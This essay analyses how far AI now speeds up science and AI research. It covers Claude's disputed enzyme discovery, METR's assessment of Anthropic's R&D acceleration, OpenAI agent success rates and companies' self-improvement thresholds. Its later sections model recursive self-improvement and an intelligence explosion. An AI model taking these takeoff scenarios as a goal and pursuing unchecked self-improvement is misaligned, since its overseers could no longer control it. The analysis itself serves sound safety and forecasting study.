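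That puts GPT-5 at level 3, the same level as Adam. GPT-5 could draw on published biology and plan without a hand-built logical model, which should make such a system much easier to apply to a new problem. But it worked on one test protein, towards a goal that was easy to measure, and people still handled the supplies and improved the laboratory procedures. The reactions also take only hours, and few experiments in biology are as convenient.

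### Who found the enzymes?

On 23 September 2026, Anthropic announced in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) that Claude had discovered a new enzyme system "with only high-level direction from our scientists". CRISPR is a bacterial defence against viruses that biologists turned into a gene-editing tool. They first noticed it as an odd repeating pattern in DNA, and Claude had found another such pattern.

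The company's scientists told Claude to look for interesting new reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA, and gave it five examples. About 950 agents searched for 21 hours, found more than 200,000 reverse transcriptase genes, and picked out 20 for a closer look. One agent noticed that in some large viruses that infect bacteria, the gene for an unusual reverse transcriptase sits beside another gene and a row of repeated DNA units, each about 200 letters long. Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues named these enzymes ARTs in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*. They argue that a conventional search would have missed the pattern because it sorts genes by features listed beforehand.

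A few days later Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said his group had been studying the same systems for four years. He first came across the enzymes in 2022, and a company he advised included them in a 2023 patent filing. His group hadn't published its work but had used Claude heavily. Mestre shared drafts of his dissertation and of a paper on the enzymes, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). He later said Claude also had access to parts of the group's Google Drive and its Slack messages, according to Sabah's *Yapay zekadan "çalıntı bilimsel keşif" iddiası* (2026).

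Anthropic replied that it knew of no published description of the system, that it had not trained Claude on user transcripts, and that its biologists had no access to them. Mestre says he can't show that anyone took his work. He told CNN he thinks it more plausible that the search involved more prior knowledge and human direction than "autonomous discovery" suggests. Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* carries that interview.

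The finding was probably new to the published literature but not to specialists. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer in San Francisco, told The New York Times that many people in the field knew about Mestre's systems. It is harder to tell whether Claude made the finding independently. Yoon and colleagues report that its session records show it finding the repeats by reading the DNA directly, which counts against the idea that it simply recalled them. The records can't show whether something in its training made it more likely to look there.

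Anthropic could repeat the search with a model whose training ended before Mestre's group found the repeats. If that model found them too, the suspicion of copying would be much weaker, although a failure might only mean that the older model was less capable. The Irish Times notes that the scientists did not describe their precise prompts. Publishing the full instructions would help settle how much direction people gave.

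The claim of autonomy also covers only part of the research. People chose the type of enzyme and carried out all the laboratory experiments, and nobody yet knows what the enzyme system does, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*. Still, Claude had to decide for itself what was interesting in a huge amount of data. Gustavo Sudre, a professor at King's College London, called that "a real shift" from asking a model to analyse a given dataset, but he warned that most of the work is in turning an interesting pattern into useful knowledge.

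### What still needs hands

Robots do well when samples come in standard containers and the steps stay the same. Much laboratory work is less regular. Somebody has to dissect a tissue without damaging it, weigh out a powder that clumps, or get a clean sample from a muddy field. Engineers can automate any one of these tasks if a laboratory repeats it often enough to pay for the machine, but in exploratory research a scientist may do a procedure three times and never need it again.

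Faults are also hard to find because the same result can have different causes. If a cell culture dies, the drug may be toxic, or the incubator may have warmed up overnight. King says more autonomous systems will need to "distinguish a failed theory from a failed experiment." He also points out that a robot may issue the right command and still fail to carry it out physically. A person in the room might notice a smell or a bubble in a tube, but a robot detects only what it has sensors for.

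Some laboratory techniques never get written down. In the 1970s the sociologist Harry Collins studied laboratories that were trying to build a new kind of laser. He found that none succeeded from published instructions alone, and that those that succeeded had been in touch with people who had already built one. A language model trained on papers would be in the same position as the laboratories that failed. Recordings of skilled technicians at work might supply some of the missing knowledge, but someone would have to make them.

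New instruments are the hardest case, because a system has to recognise that its equipment is inadequate for the question and then build a suitable instrument. Adam could never have identified the need for a microscope. A more capable system could design one and order the parts, but a person would probably have to assemble and adjust it.

Yuval Elani, who works on biochemical technologies at Imperial College London, told CNN in autumn 2026 that robots need to do the "fiddly one-off experimental tasks" that a good student does almost by instinct. From what he has seen of automation, he said, "we aren't really close". This is one informed opinion, and robots may improve quickly, but the results from A-Lab and Ginkgo don't contradict it, because those laboratories ran thousands of similar operations rather than one-off tasks. Anthropic says it is investing in hardware that would let AI agents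 operate physical devices safely.

AI could lead science even if people still did the physical work. A technician who follows an AI system's instructions does the work without directing it, much like the attendants who refilled Adam's supplies. Laboratories could let AI choose the questions and judge the results long before anyone builds a robot as dexterous as a graduate student. Until then, relying on technicians would limit how fast the system could work and how many experiments it could run.

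### How much faster a project can get

If AI speeds up a share *s* of a project's working time by a factor of *k*, and the rest takes as long as before, the whole project speeds up by

1 / ((1 − *s*) + *s*/*k*).

Computer engineers know this as Amdahl's law. In a 100-week project, reading, planning, programming and analysis might take 60 weeks and experiments 40. If AI does the first group of tasks 100 times as fast, *s* is 0.6 and *k* is 100. The 60 weeks shrink to 0.6, the experiments still take 40, and the project finishes in 40.6 weeks, about 2.5 times as fast. Making the AI a million times as fast would save only about four more days.

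The result therefore depends heavily on how much of the time goes into experiments. Anthropic says that an experienced scientist would have needed weeks to months for the analysis that its agents did in 21 hours. If the analysis would have taken two months and finding out what the enzymes do takes another two years, saving those two months shortens the project by only about 8%. Other projects spend far more of their time on paperwork and data. Fortune's *Anthropic announces partnerships with Allen Institute and Howard Hughes Medical Institute* (2026) describes AI agents at two research institutes that work on analysis, annotation and coordination, tasks that can stretch a project over years.

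Much of the time in a clinical trial is spent waiting. Suppose a trial takes four years, with six months for design, a year to recruit patients, two years of observation after the last patient joins, and six months for analysis. If AI makes the design and analysis 100 times as fast, the trial still takes just over three years, which is 1.33 times as fast overall. Even if recruitment took no time, the two years of observation would limit the overall speed-up to about 2 times.

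A better drug would help in a different way, because a large effect shows up in fewer patients. For a standard comparison of two groups, with an 80% chance of detecting the effect, each group needs roughly

*n* = 16/*d*²

patients, where *d* is the drug's average effect divided by the usual spread between patients (the standard deviation). A drug with *d* = 0.2 needs about 400 patients per group, and one with *d* = 0.4 needs about 100. If recruitment then takes three months instead of a year, the trial in the example takes about 2.3 years, and the overall speed-up is nearly 1.8. The observation period gets shorter only if doctors can rely on an early sign, such as the amount of virus in the blood, to predict what will happen to patients later. Someone first has to show that the sign is reliable, which usually takes long trials.

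### A century of biology in ten years

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that powerful AI could compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years. He calls this the "compressed 21st century", and it amounts to a speed-up of about ten. With *k* = 100, the formula gives a speed-up of ten only if AI accelerates 91% of the working time, leaving at most 9% for experiments. Experiments take up far more than 9% of the time in most laboratory projects, and the share is even larger in clinical trials.

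Amodei acknowledges that the speed of biological processes in cells and animals limits how fast experiments can go, and he gives this as a reason for not expecting a century of progress in a single year. The AI he describes is smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields, and it designs and directs research rather than just analysing data faster. He gives three main reasons why it could still speed up progress tenfold.

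**Better experiments.** Amodei thinks that a few discoveries, such as CRISPR, drive much of the progress in biology, and that many of them could have been made earlier. Biologists knew about the CRISPR repeats in bacterial DNA for about 25 years before anyone used the system to edit genes. The formula assumes that a project keeps the same steps, so it leaves out the time saved by choosing better experiments. If only one of ten possible experiments would work, a scientist who picks it first can skip the other nine.

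Millions of copies of an AI system could work on different questions at once. This would produce more results without shortening any single experiment. It can't speed up a series of experiments that each depend on the one before, and it would need far more laboratories, animals and patients than exist now.

**Simulation.** If a computer could predict what a drug will do in the body, researchers could skip many experiments. This would have the largest effect of the three, but it is the furthest from what AI can do now. A simulation can't be more reliable than the measurements it is based on, and for most processes in the human body those measurements don't exist yet.

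In *Levers for Biological Progress* (2025), Niko McCarty replies to Amodei that intelligence alone won't be enough and that experiments must become faster and cheaper. An AI system could work on that problem too, so the two positions are closer than they look. Sudre's remark about the gap between a pattern and useful knowledge is a stronger challenge. If most of the work lies in closing that gap, *s* is small in the projects that matter most.

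Amodei's argument seems strongest when applied to the choice of drugs. About nine in ten drugs that enter human trials never win approval. If AI chose candidates so well that three in ten succeeded, the same number of trials would produce three times as many medicines, although each would take as long as before to reach patients. Some early support comes from *Claude accelerates protein design*, in which Anthropic reports that Claude matched or outperformed leading human experts at designing proteins that bind to a variety of targets. But binding to a target in a test tube is an early step, and drugs often fail later because they are unsafe or the target has little to do with the disease.

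A tenfold speed-up across all of biology therefore looks unlikely within a decade of such AI arriving, though some parts could speed up that much. Studies of ageing or of slow diseases such as Alzheimer's would gain the least, because patients change over years. Even a 2.5-fold speed-up, if it lasted from now until 2056, would fit 75 years of research at today's pace into 30. Slow experiments would hold back human scientists as much as AI, so they limit how much science gets done by 2056 more than whether humans or AI direct it.

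## How far AI now does the research that improves AI

AI experiments run on computers, and a small one gives a result within hours, while a drug trial can require two years of observation. A system that discovers a better way to train AI can also make its own successor a better researcher, perhaps in biology and physics as well, whereas discovering a better drug doesn't make a system better at discovering the next one. AI R&D, the research and engineering that produce better AI systems, therefore matters more for timelines than any other field. *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, a pilot study from METR, cites economic models in which automating this work compresses many years of progress into months.

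Large experiments are slower. Training a leading model can take months and ties up chips that other experiments need. A shortage of computing power could hold back OpenAI's research more as other bottlenecks ease, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026).

Most public evidence about AI's part in AI research used to come from company announcements. In November 2026, METR published an outside assessment of Anthropic, and OpenAI published new success rates for the tasks its researchers give to agents.

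### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. The company gave METR data on training, computing power and the test scores of unreleased models, and let it interview staff, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from AI companies, though they give it free use of their models, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

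METR estimates in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast in October 2026 as between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate covers only well-specified tasks, and METR thinks the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times as fast, which would mean between about four months and two years of extra progress per year.

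People still direct the work. Staff told METR that the company's research advances mainly with AI assistance rather than through fully autonomous contributions, although METR saw signs that autonomous contributions will soon play a larger role. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, says METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his post. The company's research is therefore mostly at level 2 on King's scale.

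### Where the figure of 1.9 comes from

The part of the assessment that outsiders can follow best uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Tests of AI wear out quickly. Models soon score nearly full marks on the old ones, and earlier models score close to zero on the new ones, so no single test covers several years. The index gets round this with item response theory, which examiners use to compare pupils who sat different papers. In its usual form, each model has an ability *C*, each test has a difficulty *D*, and the expected score is

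score = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*a*(*C* − *D*))).

The number *a* sets how sharply a test separates weak models from strong ones. A model whose ability equals a test's difficulty scores 50% on it. A computer finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the known scores, which makes it possible to compare two models that never took the same test. Anthropic's version covers about 300 models and hundreds of tests, most of them internal, according to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on the company's method.

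Anthropic then plots the scores against time and fits two straight lines that meet at a break. The acceleration is the second slope divided by the first. For example, if the index rose by 10 points a year before the break and 19 points a year after it, the acceleration would be 1.9. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that 1.9 is METR's figure for the period since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

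The ratio depends as much on the old rate as on the new one. METR warns that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. In the example, if the normal rate was 13 points a year, 19 points is an acceleration of only about 1.5 times. The index also measures tasks that a computer can easily check, so it may exaggerate the real improvement. The rejected papers from the six-day runs suggest that it does.

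Outsiders also cannot test the newest models in the data. Anthropic finished training three of them between July and October and has not released them. The system card for Claude Haiku 5.5, the technical document that accompanied the model, gave an acceleration of 1.7, and METR attributes its own higher figure to the newer models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that someone can argue from the public models alone for one jump, at Claude Mythos, and an otherwise unchanged rate, but he considers the internal models decisive evidence against this. He is probably right if their scores are comparable with those of the older models, but only Anthropic and METR can check.

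This kind of confidence interval accounts for the scatter of the points around the lines, but not for an unrepresentative baseline or a biased set of tests, which is presumably why METR's overall range is wider than the interval. METR has also examined public models separately. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research are growing fast and becoming harder to measure.

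### How much of the acceleration AI caused

METR is confident that Anthropic's acceleration did not come from increasing its training compute faster than before. METR estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of it, but says this number is very uncertain.

If the pace doubled from 1 to 2, the simplest reading of the 80% is that AI supplied 0.8 of the increase. Without AI the rate would have been 1.2, so AI multiplied the pace by 2/1.2, or about 1.7, rather than 2. The same calculation gives about 1.2 at the bottom of METR's range and 2.1 at the top. It leaves out whatever help AI was already giving before October 2025.

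Outsiders can't check the 80% figure. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers go faster. McCandlish accepts that this makes METR's work harder to verify, but says explaining exactly what drives the speed-up would show others how to achieve it. Even with all the evidence, researchers at METR and Anthropic were unsure how to combine it, because much of it had several plausible interpretations.

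There are still some reasons to trust METR's judgement. It had the right to say when Anthropic had removed something important, and it did so. It also criticised Anthropic's public report in August, which it found "overall understates the level of acceleration". According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. Because the findings contradicted METR's expectations, it is less likely to have seen what it hoped to see.

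The acceleration may have other explanations. Ramez Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that much of Anthropic's publicly visible gain came from catching up with the leading companies, which is easier than moving ahead of them. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration, though they don't determine how much came from AI. This doesn't directly contradict METR on training compute, because companies also spend money on staff, data and small experiments. But METR's estimate that AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration leaves only 20% for everything else, so it is too high if Imas and Garicano's "much" means half.

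OpenAI is a useful comparison because its researchers also rely heavily on agents. On its internal version of the Epoch index, the leading models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with Epoch's own estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024. That is only 17% faster, and even this difference may not be real, because the figures come from different versions of the index and overlapping periods. If agents alone nearly doubled the pace at Anthropic, we would expect a clearer effect at OpenAI.

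OpenAI's use of agents rose most steeply in the summer and autumn of 2026, and a model released in September contains ideas that people tested months earlier, so the effect of that summer's work might not appear until 2027. Still, the comparison makes it more likely that catching up explains part of Anthropic's 1.9.

### Twelve times as productive

Anthropic's staff gave much higher figures than METR did. In informal Slack polls, users of the company's most capable internal model said on average that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. A few months earlier, they had said about 6 times for Claude Mythos 5.

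METR treats the polls as very weak evidence because people answered with little effort. Developers can also be wrong about whether AI helps them at all. In a 2025 METR trial, 16 experienced programmers took 19% longer on tasks when they were allowed to use AI tools, yet afterwards believed the tools had made them 20% faster, according to IBM's *本当にAIでコーディングが速くなりますか?*. Those tools were much weaker than today's, so the slowdown is weak evidence about current models, but the misjudgement is still a reason to distrust self-reports. METR (2026) also criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample, coarse questions and framing.

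Even an accurate 12 would be compatible with METR's estimate for the company. In the formula for speeding up part of a project, a factor of 12 on 55% of the work doubles the overall pace:

1 / (0.45 + 0.55/12) ≈ 2.0.

The other 45% might be time spent waiting for training runs or for access to chips. People also tend to use AI most for the tasks it does best, so a researcher who writes twelve times as much code may have wanted only twice as much.

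OpenAI asked 101 people in its research organisation a better question: what would they give up for three months to keep their coding agents? The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power. If a team of 60 with agents is worth as much as a team of 100 without them, each person with agents is worth about 1.7 people without them. The trade was hypothetical, and a team that loses 40% of its staff doesn't lose exactly 40% of its output. But the question made people weigh the agents against something they would miss, and the resulting estimate of 1.7 is far below 12.

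### What OpenAI's agents finish alone

OpenAI published its first measurements in September in *Research acceleration* (2026) and updated them in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). The agents' estimated success rate without help rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that would take four to eight hours.

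Researchers wanted these tasks done for their own work, which in one respect makes them better evidence than a benchmark. But the success rate is harder to interpret, because researchers choose which tasks to give the agents. As the agents improve, researchers may give them harder tasks, which would lower the success rate, or learn which tasks they do well, which would raise it. OpenAI warns that the mix of tasks may have changed.

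A success rate near one half saves less time than it might seem. Suppose that a task would take a researcher three hours, that checking the agent's attempt takes half an hour, and that a failed attempt is useless. At 46%, the task costs her

0.5 + 0.54 × 3 ≈ 2.1 hours

on average, so she works about 1.4 times as fast. At March's 23% it costs her 2.8 hours, and the agent hardly helps. In practice a failed attempt often contains something usable, and she can do other work while the agent runs, so the real gain could be larger. She also gains more if she can start several agents at once and check the results quickly.

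The rates differ greatly between kinds of work:

| Task | Success without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments to train and test models | 29% |
| Writing the code that runs finished models for users | 25% |

For broader categories, TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. The agents do best at monitoring and explaining, and worst at building things that other parts of a large system depend on. A mistake in a training environment is more serious than one in a summary because it can spoil every model trained there.

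By October, the median researcher's daily agent usage was worth $2,400 at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and usage at the 90th percentile was worth $23,000. More than two-thirds of researchers ran at least four agents at once, and more than a tenth ran at least sixteen, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Agents worked 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher each day, up from half a day when the measurements began.

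More work by agents doesn't necessarily mean more progress. The amount of code per contributor at OpenAI has grown several-fold since before 2025, and the number of experiments per researcher reached a record in August. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents* reports that OpenAI cautions that such figures are easier to collect than to interpret. It also reports that agents' output for a typical research employee had grown 124-fold since December. The index scores of OpenAI's models show no comparable jump, though they are too rough to rule out a real acceleration. Some of the extra output probably goes into attempts that fail, or into work that people would previously have skipped as not worth their time.

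People still come up with most of the ideas. OpenAI's specialists in post-training (the stage that turns a raw model into a useful one) and in safety credited people with all the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra, although AI helped carry them out. Specialists in pre-training, the earlier and largest stage, had worked out some solutions with Codex, and one said Codex had suggested important ideas. OpenAI sorted its agents' work in September into six phases, from choosing a direction to communicating the results, and found that high-level planning was rare.

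OpenAI's researchers also think they are still better than AI at choosing promising directions and at judging the quality of code, data and scientific writing. One pre-training specialist agreed but was not at all sure the advantage would last. Their view matches that of Kirgis and colleagues, who also found AI agents weak in research taste and in judging whether a result is good enough.

### Sixteen minutes or two hours

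Naam uses OpenAI's data to argue that famous forecasts have badly overestimated AI. He calculates that OpenAI's agents succeed 80% of the time only on tasks of about 16 minutes or less, even after he adjusts for ambiguous requests and broken tools. He gets about nine minutes from similar data released by Google. Estimates based on the capability index and METR's benchmark are 33 times his figure for OpenAI and 41 times his figure for Google.

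Differences in expertise explain some of this gap. METR times a skilled programmer who doesn't know the particular code, and someone who does may be up to ten times as fast. OpenAI's researchers are experts on their own systems, so a task that METR would call three hours long might count as 20 minutes there. Even divided by ten, the benchmark estimates are still three or four times too long.

Naam's second claim is more important for the forecast. He says that the 80% time horizon on OpenAI's real work grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts imply. OpenAI's published success rates allow a rough check with the curve METR uses. If 3 and 6 hours stand for the two groups of tasks, the curve that passes through both success rates gives these horizons:

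| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Time horizon at 50% success | 54 minutes | 2 hours 21 minutes |
| Time horizon at 80% success | 13 minutes | 17 minutes |

The 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold in seven months, or doubled about every five months, which is close to the pace on benchmarks. The 80% horizon hardly moved. On these figures, the agents became much better at long tasks without becoming much more reliable at short ones, so Naam and the people he criticises could both be describing the data correctly.

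The 80% figures are sensitive to small changes in the data because the curve is extrapolated from tasks that take hours to tasks that take minutes. If the October success rate on the shorter tasks were 45% or 47% instead of 46%, the 80% horizon would be 13 or 22 minutes. Naam's estimate is close to the middle of that range, which is mildly reassuring, but the calculation can't give a precise growth rate for the 80% horizon.

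Which horizon matters depends on how easily people notice failure. A 50% success rate is useful if a researcher can see at a glance that an attempt has failed, because she can run the agent again. But if failures look like successes, she has to check everything. TechRadar reports that work that appears complete can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct. That favours Naam's stricter measure for most AI research today. The case for his measure would be weaker if agents got better at checking each other's work, which they can already do when a proof assistant is available.

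Naam's argument is stronger as a warning against using benchmark scores to infer how long a real task AI can complete than as evidence that AI is failing to speed up research. An agent that finishes less than half of its three-hour tasks can still save time, and METR's estimate of a doubled pace is for a company where people remain in charge of almost everything.

### When the companies would call it self-improvement

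Anthropic has tried to measure autonomy directly. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, it said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI R&D, up from less than 1% in February. People supervise this work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate autonomy, so a change in how they rate it would change that percentage.

The share can also rise quickly without Claude taking over the most important decisions. A team that hands all its monitoring of training runs to AI transfers a large block of work, but people still decide what to train. The index could therefore approach 100% while people still do a small but important part of the work. This is a weakness in Benjamin Todd's extrapolation, quoted by Mowshowitz, from the index to nearly full automation by the end of 2027.

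OpenAI rates GPT-6.2 Astra "High" for AI self-improvement under its Preparedness Framework, which sets out the levels of ability at which it takes extra precautions. In the April 2025 version of the framework, High means that, compared with 2024, a model helps every OpenAI researcher about as much as a very good mid-career research engineer would. The next level, Critical, requires AI research without people, shown either by an agent that outperforms human research scientists or by a new generation of models arriving in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, with that pace sustained for several months. Because High requires only assistance, a model can reach it while people supply all the main ideas, as they reportedly did for the post-training of GPT-6.2 Astra.

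Anthropic's equivalent is "dramatic acceleration", which Naam describes as the point at which AI doubles the company's pace of progress. Naam says Anthropic expects to reach it soon. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the company said in August that AI had made its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe its pace had doubled. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company kept its estimate of the risk from automated R&D at "low", though with less conviction, because its models had become too capable for its best task-based tests. By late September, according to Mowshowitz, the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more.

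In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risks from the mid-July models were low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, goes further and says that, on her reading of METR's assessment and Anthropic's policy, the company appears to have already passed "dramatic acceleration".

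Whether she is right depends partly on what counts toward the threshold. The pace of progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled, which would be enough if the whole acceleration counts. If only AI's contribution counts, METR's central figures imply a factor of about 1.7, which falls short, although the top of its range would pass. The baseline could also change the answer, because the threshold is easier to reach when the comparison is with an earlier, slower period.

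McCandlish said in November that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks, including where it stands against its policy. The most informative addition would be a list of the changes that most improved its recent models and who or what first proposed each one. If people proposed nearly all of them, Claude has mainly helped people test their ideas faster, and the supply of good ideas could soon limit the pace. If Claude proposed a growing share, that limit would start to ease too.

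## Whether automated AI research would lead to superintelligence

AI could speed up AI research for years without producing superintelligence. Each improvement gives researchers better AI to work with, but it also leaves fewer easy discoveries to make. The outcome depends on which effect is stronger.

### Good's argument

Good's 1965 argument for an intelligence explosion has four steps:

1. People can build an ultraintelligent machine, one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity.
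2. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine is a better designer than the people who built it.
3. A better designer could build a better machine than they did.
4. The new machine could do the same in turn, and there would "unquestionably be an intelligence explosion".

The modern version assumes less in step 1, because it needs only an AI that is better than people at AI research. Step 2 is nearly true by definition, although someone still has to supply the chips and electricity. Step 3 is plausible unless the original builders were lucky or had come close to the best design their hardware allowed.

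Step 4 is the weak one because it leaves out how large each improvement is and how long it takes. Suppose the second machine is 10% better than the first, the third is 5% better than the second, the fourth is 2.5% better than the third, and so on. Every machine improves on its designer, yet none is more than about 21% better than the first. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, make the same objection to Good, arguing that an explosion may not follow if ideas become harder to find or if some other input runs short.

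*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) interprets Good's argument as describing a feedback process in technological development, which can run through AI agents, people, automated tests and data centres together. The argument therefore doesn't require a program that rewrites its own code, but the improvements from one round must add to the ability to make improvements in the next. Some improvements might not do this. A better tool for monitoring training runs, for example, might save time without making the next discovery any easier.

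### A model of the feedback

Economists who study growth have a simple equation for this:

*g* = *c* × *R*^*λ* × *A*^(−*β*)

Here *A* is the level of AI software, measured by how little computing power it needs to reach a given ability. By one measure from Cunningham and colleagues, the computing power needed to match the 2019 language model GPT-2 fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. *R* is the research effort, *g* is the growth rate of *A*, and the constant *c* only sets the units.

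The two exponents represent the competing effects. *λ* (lambda) measures how much extra effort helps. If *λ* is 1, doubling the effort doubles the growth rate. It is lower if researchers duplicate each other's work. *β* (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If *β* is 1, making the software twice as good halves the growth rate that the same effort produces.

While people do the research, *R* depends on hiring. If AI does all of it, *R* rises with *A*, because software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. The growth rate is then proportional to *A*^(*λ* − *β*). It rises as the software improves if *λ*/*β* is above 1 and falls if the ratio is below 1. With *β* = 1 and a first doubling that takes a year, the model gives these results:

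| | *λ* = 1.2 | *λ* = 1 | *λ* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of each doubling compared with the last | 0.87 times | the same | 1.15 times |
| Time for ten doublings, a 1,000-fold improvement | 5.8 years | 10 years | 20 years |

At *λ* = 1.2, the equation makes *A* infinite in less than eight years, because any number of doublings fits within that time. No real quantity becomes infinite, so the ratio must fall at some point. Cunningham and colleagues reserve the term "intelligence explosion" for the infinite case and study "self-sustaining acceleration", in which AI progress speeds up without any growth in human labour or computing power. At *λ* = 0.8, the feedback fades, meaning that each doubling takes longer than the last, but the software would still improve 1,000-fold in 20 years.

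The speed depends on the values of *λ* and *β* as well as their ratio. With *λ* = 0.6 and *β* = 0.5, the ratio is again 1.2, but each doubling takes 0.93 times as long as the last instead of 0.87.

AI probably won't take over all the research at once. In Tom Davidson's 2023 model, it takes over gradually, and the feedback grows stronger as it does. Progress is continuous but very fast. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, he expected about three years between AI that could do 20% of jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that could do all of them, with significantly superhuman AI within another year.

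### Estimates of the ratio

Nicholas Bloom and colleagues asked in 2020 whether ideas are getting harder to find. According to Cunningham and colleagues' summary of the evidence, steady progress in industries from agriculture to semiconductors has required ever more research effort. This means *β* is above zero in the equation, so progress can't accelerate with a fixed number of human researchers. If better software also supplies more researchers, whether progress accelerates depends on how *β* compares with *λ*.

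The history of AI gives a rough way to do this. If software improved at a steady rate while research effort grew, the extra effort must have just offset the extra difficulty. The ratio *λ*/*β* then equals the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of effort. Cunningham and colleagues assume that both have tripled each year, which gives a ratio of exactly 1, the borderline between the two cases. But they also list very different estimates of software progress. If effort still triples each year, those estimates imply these ratios:

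| What the estimate covers | Software improvement per year | Implied *λ*/*β* |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training of small models | 1.5-fold | 0.4 |
| Pre-training of the largest models | 2.5-fold | 0.8 |
| Pre-training, older estimate | 3-fold | 1.0 |
| The whole training process | 3.5-fold | 1.1 |
| The whole training process, newer estimate | 10-fold | 2.1 |

The growth of effort is also uncertain. Staff numbers at leading companies grew two- to threefold a year, and assuming twofold growth, the value in the middle row would be 1.6 instead of 1.

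In a 2025 report for the research organisation Forethought, Daniel Eth and Davidson found that AI software has probably improved faster than research effort has grown, so the ratio of the two growth rates is probably above 1. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites central estimates of about 1.2 to 1.9 from the history of three areas of AI research, according to 董, in *“AI教父”Hinton首篇RSI论文*. Eth and Davidson also co-wrote this paper, so the two works don't count as independent support. The 22 researchers who wrote it include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who helped found modern AI, and senior scientists from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft.

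In all these estimates, some of the progress credited to researchers may have come from bigger experiments, because computing power grew along with the number of researchers. The estimates also cover a period in which research effort grew a few-fold each year. Full automation could multiply it a thousandfold, and nobody has seen how the returns to effort change over so large an increase.

### More researchers on the same chips

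The main objection to the model is that AI researchers need computing power for their experiments as well as for thinking. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its research computing power in 2024 for experiments and only 10% for final training runs. Even a million AI researchers could do little more than discuss their ideas if they had no chips to test them on.

How much this matters depends on how far labour can substitute for computing power. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution. If computing power gets 10% cheaper relative to labour, a company with an elasticity of 0.5 will use about 5% more of it per researcher, and a company with an elasticity of 2 will use about 20% more. Suppose labour and computing power matter equally at the start, and a company multiplies its research labour while its chips stay the same. Its research effort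 then rises as follows:

| Elasticity of substitution | 10 times the labour | A million times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 times | 2 times |
| 1 | 3.2 times | 1,000 times |
| 2 | 4.3 times | about 250,000 times |

Adding researchers can raise research output only up to a ceiling if the elasticity of substitution between research labour and other inputs is below 1, but there is no ceiling if it is 1 or above. With ten times the labour, output in the three cases (below 1, at 1 and above 1) differs by a factor of about 2.4. With a million times the labour, it differs by a factor of more than 100,000. We therefore can't tell which case holds from companies that double their staff, because the differences are small at that scale.

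In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate the elasticity of substitution between labour and computing power from how AI companies responded to changes in relative prices. In their estimates, labour substitutes well for computing power if small experiments are enough, but poorly if ideas need testing at close to the scale of the largest models. Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive.

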